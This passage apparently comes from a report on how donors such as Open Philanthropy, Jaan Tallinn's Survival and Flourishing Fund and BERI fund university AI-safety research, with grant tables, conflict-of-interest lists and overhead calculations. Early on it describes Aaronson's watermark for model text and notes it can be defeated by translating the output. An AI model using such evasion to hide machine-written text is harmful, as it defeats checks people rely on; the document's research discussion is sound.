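Aaronson had spent most of a 25-year career studying the capabilities and limits of quantum computers before he worked on alignment. He says he followed Christiano, another of SPARC's founders, into the subject. Aaronson had taught him when Christiano was an undergraduate at MIT, and they wrote a paper together on quantum money. Christiano later moved into AI safety, helped start OpenAI's safety group and founded the Alignment Research Center in Berkeley.

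OpenAI recruited him in 2022. Filan (2023) introduced him on a podcast as a professor spending a year there, but he stayed for two. Ilya Sutskever and others at the company had persuaded him that seeing something work is not enough in safety. A proof is far more valuable than a successful test if an AI system might behave differently once it is more powerful.

At OpenAI, Aaronson devised a way to watermark text from a language model. The model gives each possible next word a probability and then picks one at random. He replaced the random choice with one that looks random but depends on a secret key. The probabilities stay the same, so the writing gets no worse, but anyone with the key can detect a statistical pattern in it. A student could defeat the watermark by asking for an essay in French and running it through a translator. OpenAI never used the method, partly because it feared losing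 customers, but Google DeepMind adopted something very similar.

After Aaronson returned to the University of Texas at Austin, Open Philanthropy agreed to pay for a group there. Good Ventures gives the amount as $1,650,000 over three years. In *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*, Aaronson said in the spring of 2025 that he already had two doctoral students and several undergraduates working on alignment. He wanted the group to be a "consulting shop" where alignment researchers could bring mathematical problems.

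Christiano posed one such problem. It concerns a neural network with 20 yes-or-no inputs and ten numerical outputs, where ten negative outputs at once stand for catastrophic behaviour. If the network's weights are random and each output is equally likely to be positive or negative, a given input produces catastrophe with probability 1 in 1,024. There are 1,048,576 possible inputs, so about 1,024 of them should be catastrophic. A network with none would be an astonishing coincidence unless its structure explained it. Christiano conjectures that in such cases there is always a short piece of evidence, which a computer can check quickly, that the network is not random.

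If he is right, researchers could in principle confirm, without testing every input, that a network is safe for a reason, though finding the evidence might still be hard. But in *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson suspects that a network may avoid catastrophe for reasons nobody could ever extract from it.

Aaronson and John Dunbar, an undergraduate at Austin, worked out when Christiano's question makes sense. Each artificial neuron applies a simple rule to the number it receives. One popular rule, called ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. In a deep random network, this pushes the outputs for different inputs together until they are nearly identical, which makes the question either trivial or impossible. Dunbar and Aaronson showed that very wide networks avoid this collapse exactly when the rule's average output is zero for normally distributed inputs. Subtracting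 ReLU's average of 1/√(2π), about 0.4, is enough to prevent it. (Aaronson's post has 1/√π, which appears to be a mistake.) The result lets researchers pose the conjecture for networks that resemble real AI systems, but does not settle it.

In June 2025, a few weeks after announcing the grant, Aaronson attended LessOnline, a conference for rationalist bloggers in Berkeley. He told the blogger Scott Alexander that he was finally ready to become a Rationalist and asked if there was an initiation ritual. Alexander replied that Aaronson had been initiated two decades earlier without noticing. In *Guess I’m A Rationalist Now*, Aaronson explains why he had held back for so long. He had thought the community strangely obsessed with AI, until events changed his mind. He was also a married, middle-aged professor among people in their twenties who lived in group houses, and Yudkowsky's role had seemed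 to him a little like a guru's.

His deepest reason was fear that people whose approval he wanted, including academic colleagues, would sneer at him. He says none of his beliefs changed when he adopted the name. For most purposes, then, his tie to the community predates his announcement, and the grant cannot have been a reward for it.

### How departments saw work on AI risk

Aaronson worried about his colleagues' opinion even though he had tenure. A younger researcher who needed a job had more to lose. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics saw alignment, and the researchers worried about existential risk, as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, compared the suspicion to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

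These are first-hand accounts of opinion in universities, but none describes a hiring committee's discussion. The careers in this section are also a biased sample, because they include only people whom universities appointed. Someone a committee rejected for writing about extinction would be much harder to find.

Still, the appointments show that universities were willing to hire people who worked on AI safety. Steinhardt had published on robust statistics, a subject that any good department would recognise. When Cambridge hired Krueger, his start-up funding was openly for an alignment group. He is now professor of "Robust, Reasoning and Responsible AI" in Montreal. The title does not mention extinction, but Mila's description of him begins by saying that he works to reduce the risk of it. CIFAR describes his work the same way and still made him a chair. He would presumably have described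 himself differently if this had been an obvious disqualification in 2025.

By then the subject had become popular with students. Saphra called safety research a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, and applications to MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, had grown roughly twentyfold in three years. Saphra became an assistant professor at Boston University in July 2026 (John, 2026, *Kempner Institute Celebrates Research Fellows Naomi Saphra and Alex Damian*). Many people in her field, interpretability, do not worry about extinction, so her appointment is stronger evidence of demand for the skills than of acceptance of the rationalists' concerns.

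### If the donor leaves

The main multi-year grants differ a good deal in size and length.

| Leader | Grant | Length | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, students | $1,111,000 | Three years from 2019 | $370,000 |
| Steinhardt, computing | $2,587,634 | Three years from 2025 | $863,000 |
| Krueger, Cambridge | $250,000 | Four years, probably from 2021 | $62,500 |
| Aaronson, Austin | $1,650,000 | Three years from 2025 | $550,000 |

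Steinhardt and Krueger won academic posts on their research records and then accepted money from donors. If Coefficient Giving stopped supporting them, they would keep those posts but might have to admit fewer students and run smaller experiments. Steinhardt's associate professorship normally carries tenure. Krueger's job as an assistant professor is less secure, but keeping it depends on satisfying his academic colleagues rather than a grant-maker.

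Neither could easily replace the money with government grants for the same work, since US federal agencies, according to Transformer, have little interest in alignment research. But both already have other funders and can describe much of their work as research on reliability or robustness. A researcher who studies only existential risk has fewer funding options.

A leader like Kulveit, who comes from outside the host institution, has less protection if it has not given him a permanent post. FHI's staff were on short contracts, so they lacked that protection once the faculty stopped cooperating. A more cooperative host removes that danger but still has no obligation to pay researchers when a grant runs out.

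Aaronson's job is the safest of the four, but his group is perhaps the least secure. He can go back to quantum computing full time, and he was applying for grants in that field when he announced the alignment money, though he feared that the National Science Foundation might not survive in any useful form. In December 2025 he was recruiting doctoral students and postdocs to start in autumn 2026. The postdocs' two-year fellowships would end in autumn 2028, at about the time the grant runs out. The new doctoral students would still have about three years left, since a doctorate in computer science commonly takes five years or more. They would probably need more funding to finish, and Austin could pay them to teach or Aaronson could win a renewal.

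A laboratory built around one professor also depends on that professor staying. When Krueger left Cambridge, his post there did not become a permanent chair in AI safety, as far as anyone has announced. CSER, by contrast, has outlasted several directors. Austin has a second alignment group, the AI+Human Objectives Initiative, led by a linguist, a philosopher and a computer scientist, which could continue without Aaronson if he returned to quantum computing. But it also received a grant from Coefficient Giving, as UT Austin's *Cross-Cutting Themes* reported in November 2025, so losing that donor would affect both groups.

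## Who gave the money and how they chose

James Martin and Jaan Tallinn, the first donors at Oxford and Cambridge, each agreed to help pay for a centre after finding a philosopher who shared his interests. Neither held a competition for the money. The individuals who gave FHI £760,000 before 2016 probably chose in a similar way. Such donors can act quickly, but a researcher who never meets one has nowhere to apply. In 2015, for the first time, a funder openly invited mainstream academics to propose work on AI safety.

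### Musk's ten million dollars

In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that Tallinn had co-founded the year before, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Elon Musk then pledged $10m for research on keeping AI beneficial. Musk was already an adviser to CSER, one of the university groups, which welcomed the gift (CSER 2015).

FLI set aside about $6m for a first round and invited proposals for research projects and for new centres on policy and forecasting. Nearly 300 teams applied. AI experts reviewed the first applications, finalists submitted a second, and a panel met in late June to choose the winners. The 37 winners would share about $7m over up to three years, according to *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015). They included Stuart Russell, Tom Dietterich, who was then president of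 the main American association for AI research, and a MIRI researcher.

A joint Oxford and Cambridge centre for AI policy got about a fifth of the money. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* gives the grant as $1.5m, and its *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) gives it as £1m, which was worth nearly the same at the time. This grant probably accounts for most of the $1.8m that Anders Sandberg lists as FLI's grants to FHI's researchers. The other 36 projects received an average of about $155,000, enough to pay a postdoctoral researcher for a year or two.

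One of Musk's conditions made the budget hard to spend in full. His money had to be paid out evenly, at $2m a year for three years. If the panel had spent $600,000 of the first year's money on one-year projects and the other $1.4m on three-year projects, the three-year projects would have cost $1.4m again in each of the next two years. That would have left $600,000 unspent in each of those years, or $1.2m of the $6m in total.

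Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 without this restriction, so the panel could support shorter projects as well. It also suggested that some applicants spread their work over more years, and many agreed.

Open Philanthropy was pleased with the winners but critical of how FLI, then run entirely by volunteers, handled applicants. FLI capped overhead, the share a university keeps for buildings and administration, at 15%, and some applicants did not know whether they were supposed to negotiate this with their universities. FLI also told finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that the small sums were one reason, and that this helped explain why deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners. In hindsight that was a loss, because deep learning became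 the basis of nearly every powerful AI system.

### An investigator, some advisers and a donor

Open Philanthropy usually chooses causes before it chooses grants, and its part in the 2015 round is the best-documented example. Open Philanthropy's *our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* (2025) describes a single process for all its areas, including malaria and AI, in which the first test is how important a problem is. Open Philanthropy had named AI as a priority in March 2015, so by the time FLI's applications came in, it only had to decide which work to support.

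One member of staff then investigates, in this case Howie Lempel, who read the first-round applications with Dario Amodei, a technical adviser who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Lempel's team spoke to applicants, academics and people already working on AI safety. They concluded that $6m would leave promising work unfunded, and in May they told FLI to expect at least $1m more. Representatives attended the panel's meeting in June, concentrated on the proposals near the cut-off, and settled on the sum that would fund all the proposals the panel considered strongest.

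FLI helped Open Philanthropy judge proposals while also applying for its money, so it had reasons both to be frank about weak proposals and to praise them. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), published when Open Philanthropy was still a joint project of GiveWell and Good Ventures, says FLI's early estimate of how many proposals were very strong was too high. The overestimate did little harm because Open Philanthropy could read the proposals itself.

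Formally, Open Philanthropy only recommends grants. The money belongs to Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who make the final decision. Open Philanthropy usually publishes its reasons afterwards. It notes that Nick Beckstead, who investigated the large 2018 award to FHI, reviewed the page about that award but did not write it, and that FHI's staff also reviewed the page before it went online.

This gives the investigator a good deal of influence, but for some grants Open Philanthropy used a group instead. Its Committee for Effective Altruism Support reviewed FHI's request for more money for research scholars. According to Open Philanthropy, the members' combined judgements set the final amount. It did not publish their individual figures or how it combined them. A committee limits the influence of any one enthusiast or sceptic, but also makes it harder for outsiders to tell why a grant was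 a particular size.

### Tallinn's fund, where recommenders need not agree

Tallinn took a different approach after his early gifts. In 2019 BERI, the charity that supports university groups, used about $2m of his donations to start the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund invites applications and asks outside assessors, called recommenders, how its donors should divide their money. It credits this method, the "S-process" (S for simulation), to Andrew Critch, Tallinn and Oliver Habryka.

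In outline, it has worked like this:

1. The donors choose the recommenders, usually six for a round.
2. The recommenders declare conflicts of interest and vote on them. Under the rules in use in 2021, someone with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but had to stay out of the discussion otherwise and could not fund it.
3. Each recommender draws a curve for every applicant. It starts at the value of the first dollar and falls to zero at the point where the applicant could no longer use more money.
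4. The recommenders investigate, argue in several meetings and revise their curves.
5. The donors draw similar curves for the recommenders, to settle how much money each of them controls.
6. A program gives the recommenders turns. In 2021 each turn was worth $1,000, and the program spent it on whichever applicant that recommender valued most at that moment.
7. The donors can adjust the results and may refuse any recommendation.

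To see the effect of taking turns, suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, each control $30,000 and allocate $10,000 per turn. A university laboratory, a summer camp and a policy institute have applied. The table shows how much each recommender values an applicant's first, second and third $10,000, regardless of who gives it.

| Applicant | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10, 9, 6 | 0, 0, 0 |
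| Camp | 7, 6, 5 | 7, 6, 4 |
| Institute | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 8, 5 |

Ana gives her first $10,000 to the laboratory, where she values it at 10, and Ben gives his to the institute, where he values it at 9. Ana chooses the laboratory again because she values its second $10,000 at 9 and the camp's first at only 7. Ben stays with the institute because he values its second $10,000 at 8 and the camp's first at 7. On her last turn, Ana gives to the camp, since she still values its first $10,000 at 7 but the laboratory's third at only 6. Ben then gives to the camp too, because he values its second $10,000 at 6 and the institute's third at 5. Each of the three applicants ends up with $20,000.

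If the program instead averaged the two sets of values, the camp's three instalments would score 7, 6 and 4.5; the laboratory's 5, 4.5 and 3; and the institute's 4.5, 4 and 2.5. Spending the $60,000 on the six highest-scoring instalments would give the camp $30,000, the laboratory $20,000 and the institute $10,000. Compared with taking turns, averaging favours an applicant that both people like and leaves less for one that a single person loves and the other thinks worthless.

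In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund had a Main Track with six recommenders and two smaller tracks, Fairness and Freedom, with three each. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $706,000 for Jan Kulveit's group in Prague, with $689,000 from the Freedom Track and $17,000 from the Main Track. A laboratory at Cornell got its whole $170,000 from the Fairness Track. The fund also averaged all the recommenders' curves to create an artificial extra recommender, which controlled about a tenth of the money.

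Applicants can also gain under these curves by asking for more. If the value of each extra dollar falls in a straight line, it has halved by the time a group that could use $100,000 has $50,000. For a group with the same starting value that could plausibly use $400,000, it has fallen by only an eighth at that point, so the program keeps giving that group money.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has grown quickly but not steadily. The figures up to 2024 come from its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, with rounds in the same year added together.

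| Year | Total |
|---|---|
| 2019, last quarter | $2.0m |
| 2020 | $5.4m |
| 2021 | $19.4m |
| 2022 | $18.1m |
| 2023 | $42.3m |
| 2024 | $24.0m |
| 2025 | $34.9m |
| 2026, main round | $63.6m |

The 2023 total includes $9.6m from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme with its own recommenders. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund reports that it and Lightspeed drew similar applicants and that Tallinn was the largest donor to both.

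For five years Tallinn tied his giving to the price of ether, a cryptocurrency. Tallinn (2025) writes in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* that he owed 20,000 times ether's lowest price in 2024, or $42m. His donations that year funded $51m of grants. The fund's 2024 rounds came to less than half of the $51m, so he evidently also gives a good deal outside the fund.

He also wrote that the fund's money was getting "ridiculously contested" and that he wanted applicants to raise money from more sources. In 2025 the fund therefore began making some awards as matching pledges, which pay out only if other donors contribute. These pledges made up about $9.7m, or 28%, of that year's recommendations, so the published totals include money that some groups may never receive.

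### Small grants, and the collapse of FTX

The Long-Term Future Fund, part of EA Funds, makes much smaller grants, many of them to individuals. *July 2021*, a report by its managers Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, lists $982,469 for 18 recipients, an average of about $55,000. Such a grant could cover an engineer's salary at a university group, as one did at CHAI that year, but was hardly enough to fund a centre. The fund itself relied partly on larger donors. The same report records $675,000 recently received from Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, equal to more than two-thirds of the grants it lists.

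For a time, the FTX Future Fund looked like a third major donor. The fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened to applications early in 2022. Beckstead, who had investigated Open Philanthropy's largest grants to Oxford and Berkeley, left to run it. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and he and his staff resigned.

How much universities lost in FTX's bankruptcy is hard to establish. EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* lists $100,000 from the FTX Future Fund among BERI's income up to July 2022. That was less than 1% of the roughly $17m BERI had received by then, so BERI, at least, did not depend on FTX. But the list stops four months before the bankruptcy and doesn't show whether BERI had to return any money. Good Ventures' database and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's lists cover only their own grants. A reliable total of the sums promised, paid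 and reclaimed would have to come from the bankruptcy case and the universities' accounts.

A promised grant had become, at best, a claim against a bankrupt company. Groups that already had their money were also at risk, because American bankruptcy law lets those who wind up a company try to recover certain payments from the two years before it failed, including gifts it made while insolvent. The Future Fund had existed for less than a year, so every grant it had paid fell within that period. A cautious university would have stopped spending the money until it knew whether it could keep it.

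Tallinn's fund distributed more than twice as much in 2023 as in 2022. Some of the 2023 money probably went to groups that had been counting on FTX, although the fund did not give this as a reason for the increase in its announcements.

### The same people on both sides

Several people who helped to choose recipients had worked for an applicant or did so at the time.

| Person | Tie to recipients | Role in giving money |
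|---|---|---|
| Luke Muehlhauser | Former head of MIRI | Analyst at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy |
| Nick Beckstead | Former employee and research associate of FHI | Investigated Open Philanthropy's grants to FHI |
| Daniel Dewey | FHI researcher | Helped to administer FLI's 2015 round; later investigated a grant to CHAI |
| Andrew Critch | Part-time post at CHAI; president of BERI | Set up Tallinn's fund and helped to design its method |
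| Oliver Habryka | Led the rebuilding of LessWrong | Helped to design the method; manager of the Long-Term Future Fund |
| Adam Gleave | Doctoral student at CHAI | Manager of the Long-Term Future Fund |
| Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon | MIRI | Recommenders for Tallinn's fund in 2025 |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Cambridge | Recommender for Tallinn's fund in 2025 |

In 2015 MIRI submitted two proposals to FLI, and five applicants had ties to FHI. GiveWell disclosed that Muehlhauser had just come from MIRI, and that Soares, his successor there, shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. It also disclosed that Beckstead, who took part in decisions about the grant, was a friend and former colleague of Dewey's. One applicant was a paid adviser to Open Philanthropy. GiveWell was unusually candid in publishing all this, but it did not say that anyone had recused themselves because of a tie. Open Philanthropy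 later posted a nearly identical write-up on its own website without the list of relationships.

Dewey's position in that round deserves more attention than Muehlhauser's because he worked at FHI while helping to run a competition in which FHI and CSER won by far the largest reported award. GiveWell thought the panel's choices consistently reflected the quality of the proposals, and few other places could have hosted a centre for AI policy in 2015. But GiveWell had its own ties to FHI, so its opinion is weaker evidence than an outsider's.

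Tallinn's fund has a stricter rule: a recommender with a conflict can't direct money to the applicant. The rule's effect is limited because other recommenders in the S-process can still fund that applicant. Two of the six Main Track recommenders in 2025, Soares and Bourgon, came from MIRI. MIRI got $1,607,000 that year, almost all of it from the Freedom Track and only $46,000 from the Main Track, as would be expected if the two kept out of the decision. Ó hÉigeartaigh's university received $280,000 in the 2024 round for a programme on the future of AI, but was not among the recipients in the round he helped to judge.

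Critch has the most overlapping roles. He helped found BERI, which provided the Survival and Flourishing Fund's first money, and he still works part-time at CHAI, which the fund has supported. The fund's biography of him also lists him as a co-founder of CFAR. None of this shows that he steered money to his own employers, and the recommenders change from round to round. But a researcher at another university who wanted support would have been applying to a fund set up by a colleague of their competitors at CHAI.

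Marriages and friendships are harder to trace than jobs. Scott Aaronson's group in Austin has worked on a mathematical problem from Paul Christiano. Transformer reports that Christiano is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving, but the article does not connect the marriage to any grant to a university.

These ties were probably unavoidable at first. In 2015 almost everyone who could judge an AI-safety proposal knew the people who wrote it, and a grant-maker without such contacts would have understood the work less well. Familiarity did not always prevent criticism. Beckstead published serious doubts about his old institute when he recommended money for it. The ties are harder to justify in 2026, when funders can choose assessors from a much larger field.

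### How concentrated the money is

Most of the money that can be traced came from Moskovitz and Tuna, who gave through Open Philanthropy, and from Tallinn. Moskovitz and Tuna's grants to the Oxford and Berkeley centres come to about $38m. Tallinn was a more important donor to the charities that work alongside the universities. He gave BERI over $7m directly by July 2022, according to the EA Forum, and his fund gave it another $1.6m. These gifts made up about half of BERI's income to that date, and Open Philanthropy supplied another fifth.

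In 2026 Tallinn and Moskovitz both gave through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round. When the fund invited applications, it named only Tallinn as a donor and expected to give away $20m to $40m across all its rounds. The main round alone reached $63.64m, and the fund's list shows separate amounts from Moskovitz and Tallinn for many of the awards. These amounts total about $29m from Moskovitz and $34m from Tallinn, including Tallinn's matching pledges. A group that already has money from Moskovitz through Coefficient Giving, and applies to Tallinn's fund to find a second donor, may now get part of its award from Moskovitz again.

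Most of the fund's money does not go to universities. The next table counts awards in the last three main rounds. The fourth column covers awards made through a charity for Kulveit's group, BERI's work with named partners, and a University of Chicago laboratory on existential risk.

| Round | Total | Paid to universities | Paid to university groups through a charity | Combined share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
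| 2024 | $19.9m | $1.68m | $0.13m | 9.1% |
| 2025 | $34.9m | $0.58m | $0.85m | 4.1% |
| 2026 | $63.6m | $1.05m | $1.97m | 4.7% |

Over the three rounds, universities received about $3.3m directly, less than a tenth of what Open Philanthropy has given the two centres at Oxford and Berkeley. The largest recipient in 2026 was Lightcone Infrastructure, the rationalist non-profit that runs LessWrong. It received nearly $3.7m, about three and a half times as much as all the universities on the list received directly that year.

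The 2025 results suggest that how much universities receive depends heavily on who the recommenders are. The Fairness Track controlled only $1.8m of the $34.33m recommended, but it supplied $341,000 of the $582,000 that went directly to universities. The Main Track controlled almost $15m and gave them $48,000. Its recommenders may have seen few good university proposals, but this is hard to check because the fund does not publish the ones it turns down. Still, every track could consider any applicant that had won one of the fund's small advance grants, and all three of these university applicants had, so recommenders in each track were choosing from much the same proposals.

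More money would not change the pattern much. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reran its program with larger hypothetical budgets and published the results in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). Cornell, Oxford and a joint group at Toronto and Michigan would have shared $150,000 of an extra $5m, or $460,000 of an extra $15m. In both cases, universities would have received about 3% of the new money.

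All these measures leave out the Oxford China Policy Lab, whose formal tie to the university is unclear, and BERI's general support, part of which helps university groups. Funders also change amounts after announcing them. Open Philanthropy, for example, revised its 2018 award to FHI five times. The same dollar can also appear more than once, so adding up totals from different databases will overstate how much these donors gave. Tallinn's donations to BERI, for instance, paid to start a fund that later gave money to BERI.

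### The mix in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving remains the largest source. Transformer reported that it had given more than $205m for work on advanced AI since January 2024, to recipients including universities, non-profits and individuals. Its best-documented university grants of 2025 paid for Jacob Steinhardt's computing, Aaronson's group and Anca Dragan's laboratory, and total about $5m. That is 2.4% of the $205m, but it is a minimum, because the three grants are far from a complete list and the periods don't match exactly. All three went to individual professors' groups, whereas the big awards of 2016 and 2018 went to centres.

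Tallinn's fund has also favoured small groups. In 2026 it recommended $460,000 for a laboratory at Cornell, $297,000 for a project on AI in healthcare at Berkeley and $170,000 for a laboratory in Munich. It recommended $1.58m for Kulveit's group, the ninth-largest recipient in the round, which had received $64,000 in 2024 and $706,000 in 2025. Such a large increase is welcome but hard to plan around, because new recommenders could value the group quite differently next year. Tallinn also gives outside the competition. In 2024 a committee that accepts no applications chose to give Stanford $400,000 for Erik Brynjolfsson's work on the economics of advanced AI.

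FLI has continued to support academic work, though on a smaller scale than in 2015. In 2024 Tallinn's fund ran a separate $4.1m round for computer hardware that could help enforce agreements about AI. FLI gave nearly $1m of it to the University of Southern California, Oregon State and other academic institutions, and the investor Blake Borgeson added smaller amounts. Tallinn's own money in that round went to companies.

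AI companies also pay for some university research. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than $5m for 11 recipients from a fund run by the Forum, an association of large AI developers. The California Institute of Technology received a grant for a project that uses AI to detect biological threats. Apollo Research, which also gets money from Tallinn's fund, was another recipient. The Forum's fund requests proposals on set subjects, such as biosecurity and the testing of AI agents, so it suits a laboratory with a specific project better than a centre that wants to set its own agenda.

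Governments have played a smaller part in funding these groups. The European Research Council's €2m grant to FHI is still the largest public grant on record to any of them. The clearest recent example of government support is David Krueger's Canadian research chair.

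## How the money reached university groups

When a donor awards $1,000,000 to a professor's group, the money normally goes to the university. The university's rules determine how much of it pays for research and how soon anyone can spend it. Some donors therefore also pay a charity outside the university to hire people and buy things for the group.

### Gifts and sponsored grants

A donor can name a gift's purpose, such as supporting a particular centre, but expects little in return beyond thanks and perhaps a yearly report. A sponsored grant is closer to a contract, and the funder can usually ask for detailed accounts and the return of any unspent money.

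Whether money is a gift or a grant affects indirect costs, or overhead. American universities negotiate a rate with the federal government and generally charge it on other sponsored grants too, unless the funder has a policy of paying less. They usually charge a small fee or nothing on gifts. Stuart Russell described gifts as CHAI's main support in 2022, so the university probably didn't charge the full rate on most of its money.

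A professor normally can't sign for a grant or a gift. The research office accepts grants, and the development office handles gifts. Someone then has to open an account. A new post needs a job description, a pay grade and usually an advertisement. Staff have to buy from approved suppliers and collect competing quotes for large orders. These rules protect donors and keep pay fair across thousands of employees, but they are too slow for a group that needs a programmer next week. Oxford's 308 emails over one small grant are an extreme example of the delay.

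### Dividing a million dollars

Berkeley's published indirect-cost rate for federally funded research on its campus has been about 60% in recent years. The rate applies to direct costs, not to the whole award, so a $1,000,000 grant pays for $625,000 of research and $375,000 (60% of $625,000) of indirect costs.

Some direct costs are exempt, including expensive equipment and students' tuition. If the group spends $200,000 on computers, the university takes $300,000 of the other $800,000 and leaves $500,000 for research. Research then gets $700,000, including the computers, so the university takes less from a laboratory that buys its own machines than from one that hires engineers.

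Some funders cap the overhead they will pay. The Future of Life Institute capped it at 15% in its 2015 round. The table calculates that cap as 15% of direct costs and uses an assumed fee of 5% on gifts.

| How the $1,000,000 arrives | Research | University's share |
|---|---|---|
| Grant at 60% | $625,000 | $375,000 |
| Grant at 60%, with $200,000 of equipment | $700,000 | $300,000 |
| Grant capped at 15% | $869,565 | $130,435 |
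| Gift with a 5% fee | $950,000 | $50,000 |

The cap gives researchers almost $245,000 more than the full rate would, but it doesn't reduce the cost of running their building. If the university's indirect costs really are 60% of research spending, $869,565 of research brings about $522,000 in indirect costs, and the university has to find some $391,000 of that elsewhere. The true shortfall is probably smaller, since a few extra researchers add little to the cost of a building that is already open. Still, a university has less reason to act quickly for a group whose funders pay on these terms.

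### A charity that does the spending

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) avoids most of these rules by keeping the money outside the university. A donor gives to BERI, BERI hires the person or buys the item, and the research group gets the person's help or the use of the item for free.

In July 2017, Open Philanthropy gave BERI $403,890 for its core staff and for contractors and part-time employees to help CHAI, at UC Berkeley. Open Philanthropy had the impression that academic institutions often struggle to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative support, and it thought BERI might later help other universities similarly.

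Andrew Critch founded BERI early in 2017 with a $50,000 grant, of which $14,838 came from the Long-Term Future Fund. In its first year or so, BERI also made grants to the rationalist community. Jaan Tallinn gave about $5m for its grants programme in December 2017. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, by spring 2018 BERI had awarded $200,000 to MIRI and $1m to CFAR, including $800,000 towards a permanent venue and $100,000 for the rebuilt LessWrong. Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund took over much of this grant-making from 2019.

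Sawyer Bernath ran BERI from 2020, and under him it focused on universities. It had 14 university collaborations when it surveyed its users in January 2022, and 37 two years later, according to *BERI's 2024 Goals and Predictions* (Cooper, 2024). His former deputy, Elizabeth Cooper, has since succeeded him, and Bernath's forum profile lists him as secretary and a board member.

### From application to payment

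Groups have to apply for BERI's help, and in July 2023 it invited university research groups and individual academics to apply by the end of August to become "trial collaborators". *BERI is seeking new trial collaborators* (Cooper, 2023) offered help such as equipment, software, food, expert research support and an Uber account for travel, which would be "difficult or impossible" to get through normal university channels. Open Philanthropy later added $70,000 so that BERI could accept more groups in 2024.

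Once BERI has accepted a group, the group's researchers ask BERI for what they need. Another forum post from BERI, *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty*, gives the example of hiring a research assistant for a month at two days' notice. BERI also pays contractors abroad and buys from suppliers that a university doesn't support.

Very few people handle these requests. In *BERI is Hiring*, Cooper explains that most of BERI's employees and contractors work inside the research groups and do not help run the charity. As deputy director, she spent 35% of her time on direct work for the groups, such as holding check-in calls, running hiring rounds, buying things, and processing payments and reimbursements. She spent another 15% on finance, including approving card payments and preparing for the annual audit.

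BERI can employ research engineers full-time. Its 2023 tax return, republished by the charity-data site Siviq, lists two machine-learning engineers with base pay of about $171,000 and $141,000. Both earned more than Bernath, BERI's executive director, who got $134,000. BERI can evidently pay specialists the market rate without being bound by an academic pay scale.

BERI can own the equipment that groups use. At the end of 2024 it owned equipment that originally cost $708,508, much of it probably computers for the groups. BERI also pays stipends to people who may be employees of neither BERI nor the university. It signs an agreement with each grant recipient before paying, and reviews a report on how they used the money.

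BERI can't appoint a professor, award a doctorate or admit a student. If it passes money to a university, as it did with $250,000 for Stanford in 2024, the university's rules apply again. It also can't move money freely between groups, because donors had restricted $3.4m of the $4.3m it held at the end of 2024. Researchers who change jobs may lose BERI's help. One user complained in the survey about having to move a project's operations elsewhere after leaving an organisation that BERI supported.

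### BERI's income and accounts

Tallinn and his fund had supplied about half of BERI's roughly $17m of income by July 2022. According to the EA Forum, over $3.3m of the rest came from Open Philanthropy and about $5m from smaller funders. BERI's tax returns cover the later period, up to the end of 2024.

| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $8.3m | $0.7m | $7.6m |
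| 2018 | $1.7m | $3.8m | $5.4m |
| 2019 | $0.9m | $3.5m | $2.9m |
| 2020 | $2.0m | $2.8m | $2.0m |
| 2021 | $2.8m | $2.4m | $2.4m |
| 2022 | $6.9m | $3.4m | $5.8m |
| 2023 | $7.3m | $7.0m | $6.1m |
| 2024 | $5.8m | $7.6m | $4.3m |

A payment of $1,521,400 to MATS Research, a separate charity, accounts for 84% of BERI's 2024 deficit. BERI had housed MATS, the training programme for alignment researchers. According to the 2024 return on Siviq, BERI spent $3.9m on its university collaborations, or 52% of its total spending, and $3.2m on MATS. The universities' share had been 36% in 2023.

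BERI's total income greatly overstates its support for universities. It had spent $16.7m by the end of 2022, but in July 2023 it put its administrative and operational support for university groups at just over $6m. On its home page in 2026, BERI claims more than $33m of programme spending since 2017, which would include MATS and the early grants.

BERI spent only 5.5% of its 2024 expenditure on management and fundraising. At that rate, about $945,000 of a $1,000,000 donation would go to programmes. That is close to the gift in the earlier table, but the comparison makes BERI's overheads look lower than they are, because its programme costs include much of the time staff spend hiring people and processing payments. BERI also has no campus to maintain, and when its engineers work in a university office, the university pays for the space and electricity.

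The money often passes through another organisation before it gets to BERI. Grantable, which compiles grants from tax returns, traces $19.6m to BERI between 2020 and 2024. About 80% came from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, the National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable, all of which manage donor-advised funds, accounts from which a donor recommends grants. Only $307,000 is listed under Good Ventures' own name. The returns therefore often don't identify the original donor.

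### Payments for Berkeley, Stanford and Oxford

The best-documented case is a two-year, $705,000 grant that Open Philanthropy recommended in 2019 for BERI's work with CHAI. It paid for machine-learning researchers on BERI's payroll for one year and other support for CHAI for two years. According to Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy had already given BERI $250,000 that January to hire engineers, because it had come to believe from professors and students that they could help CHAI make more progress.

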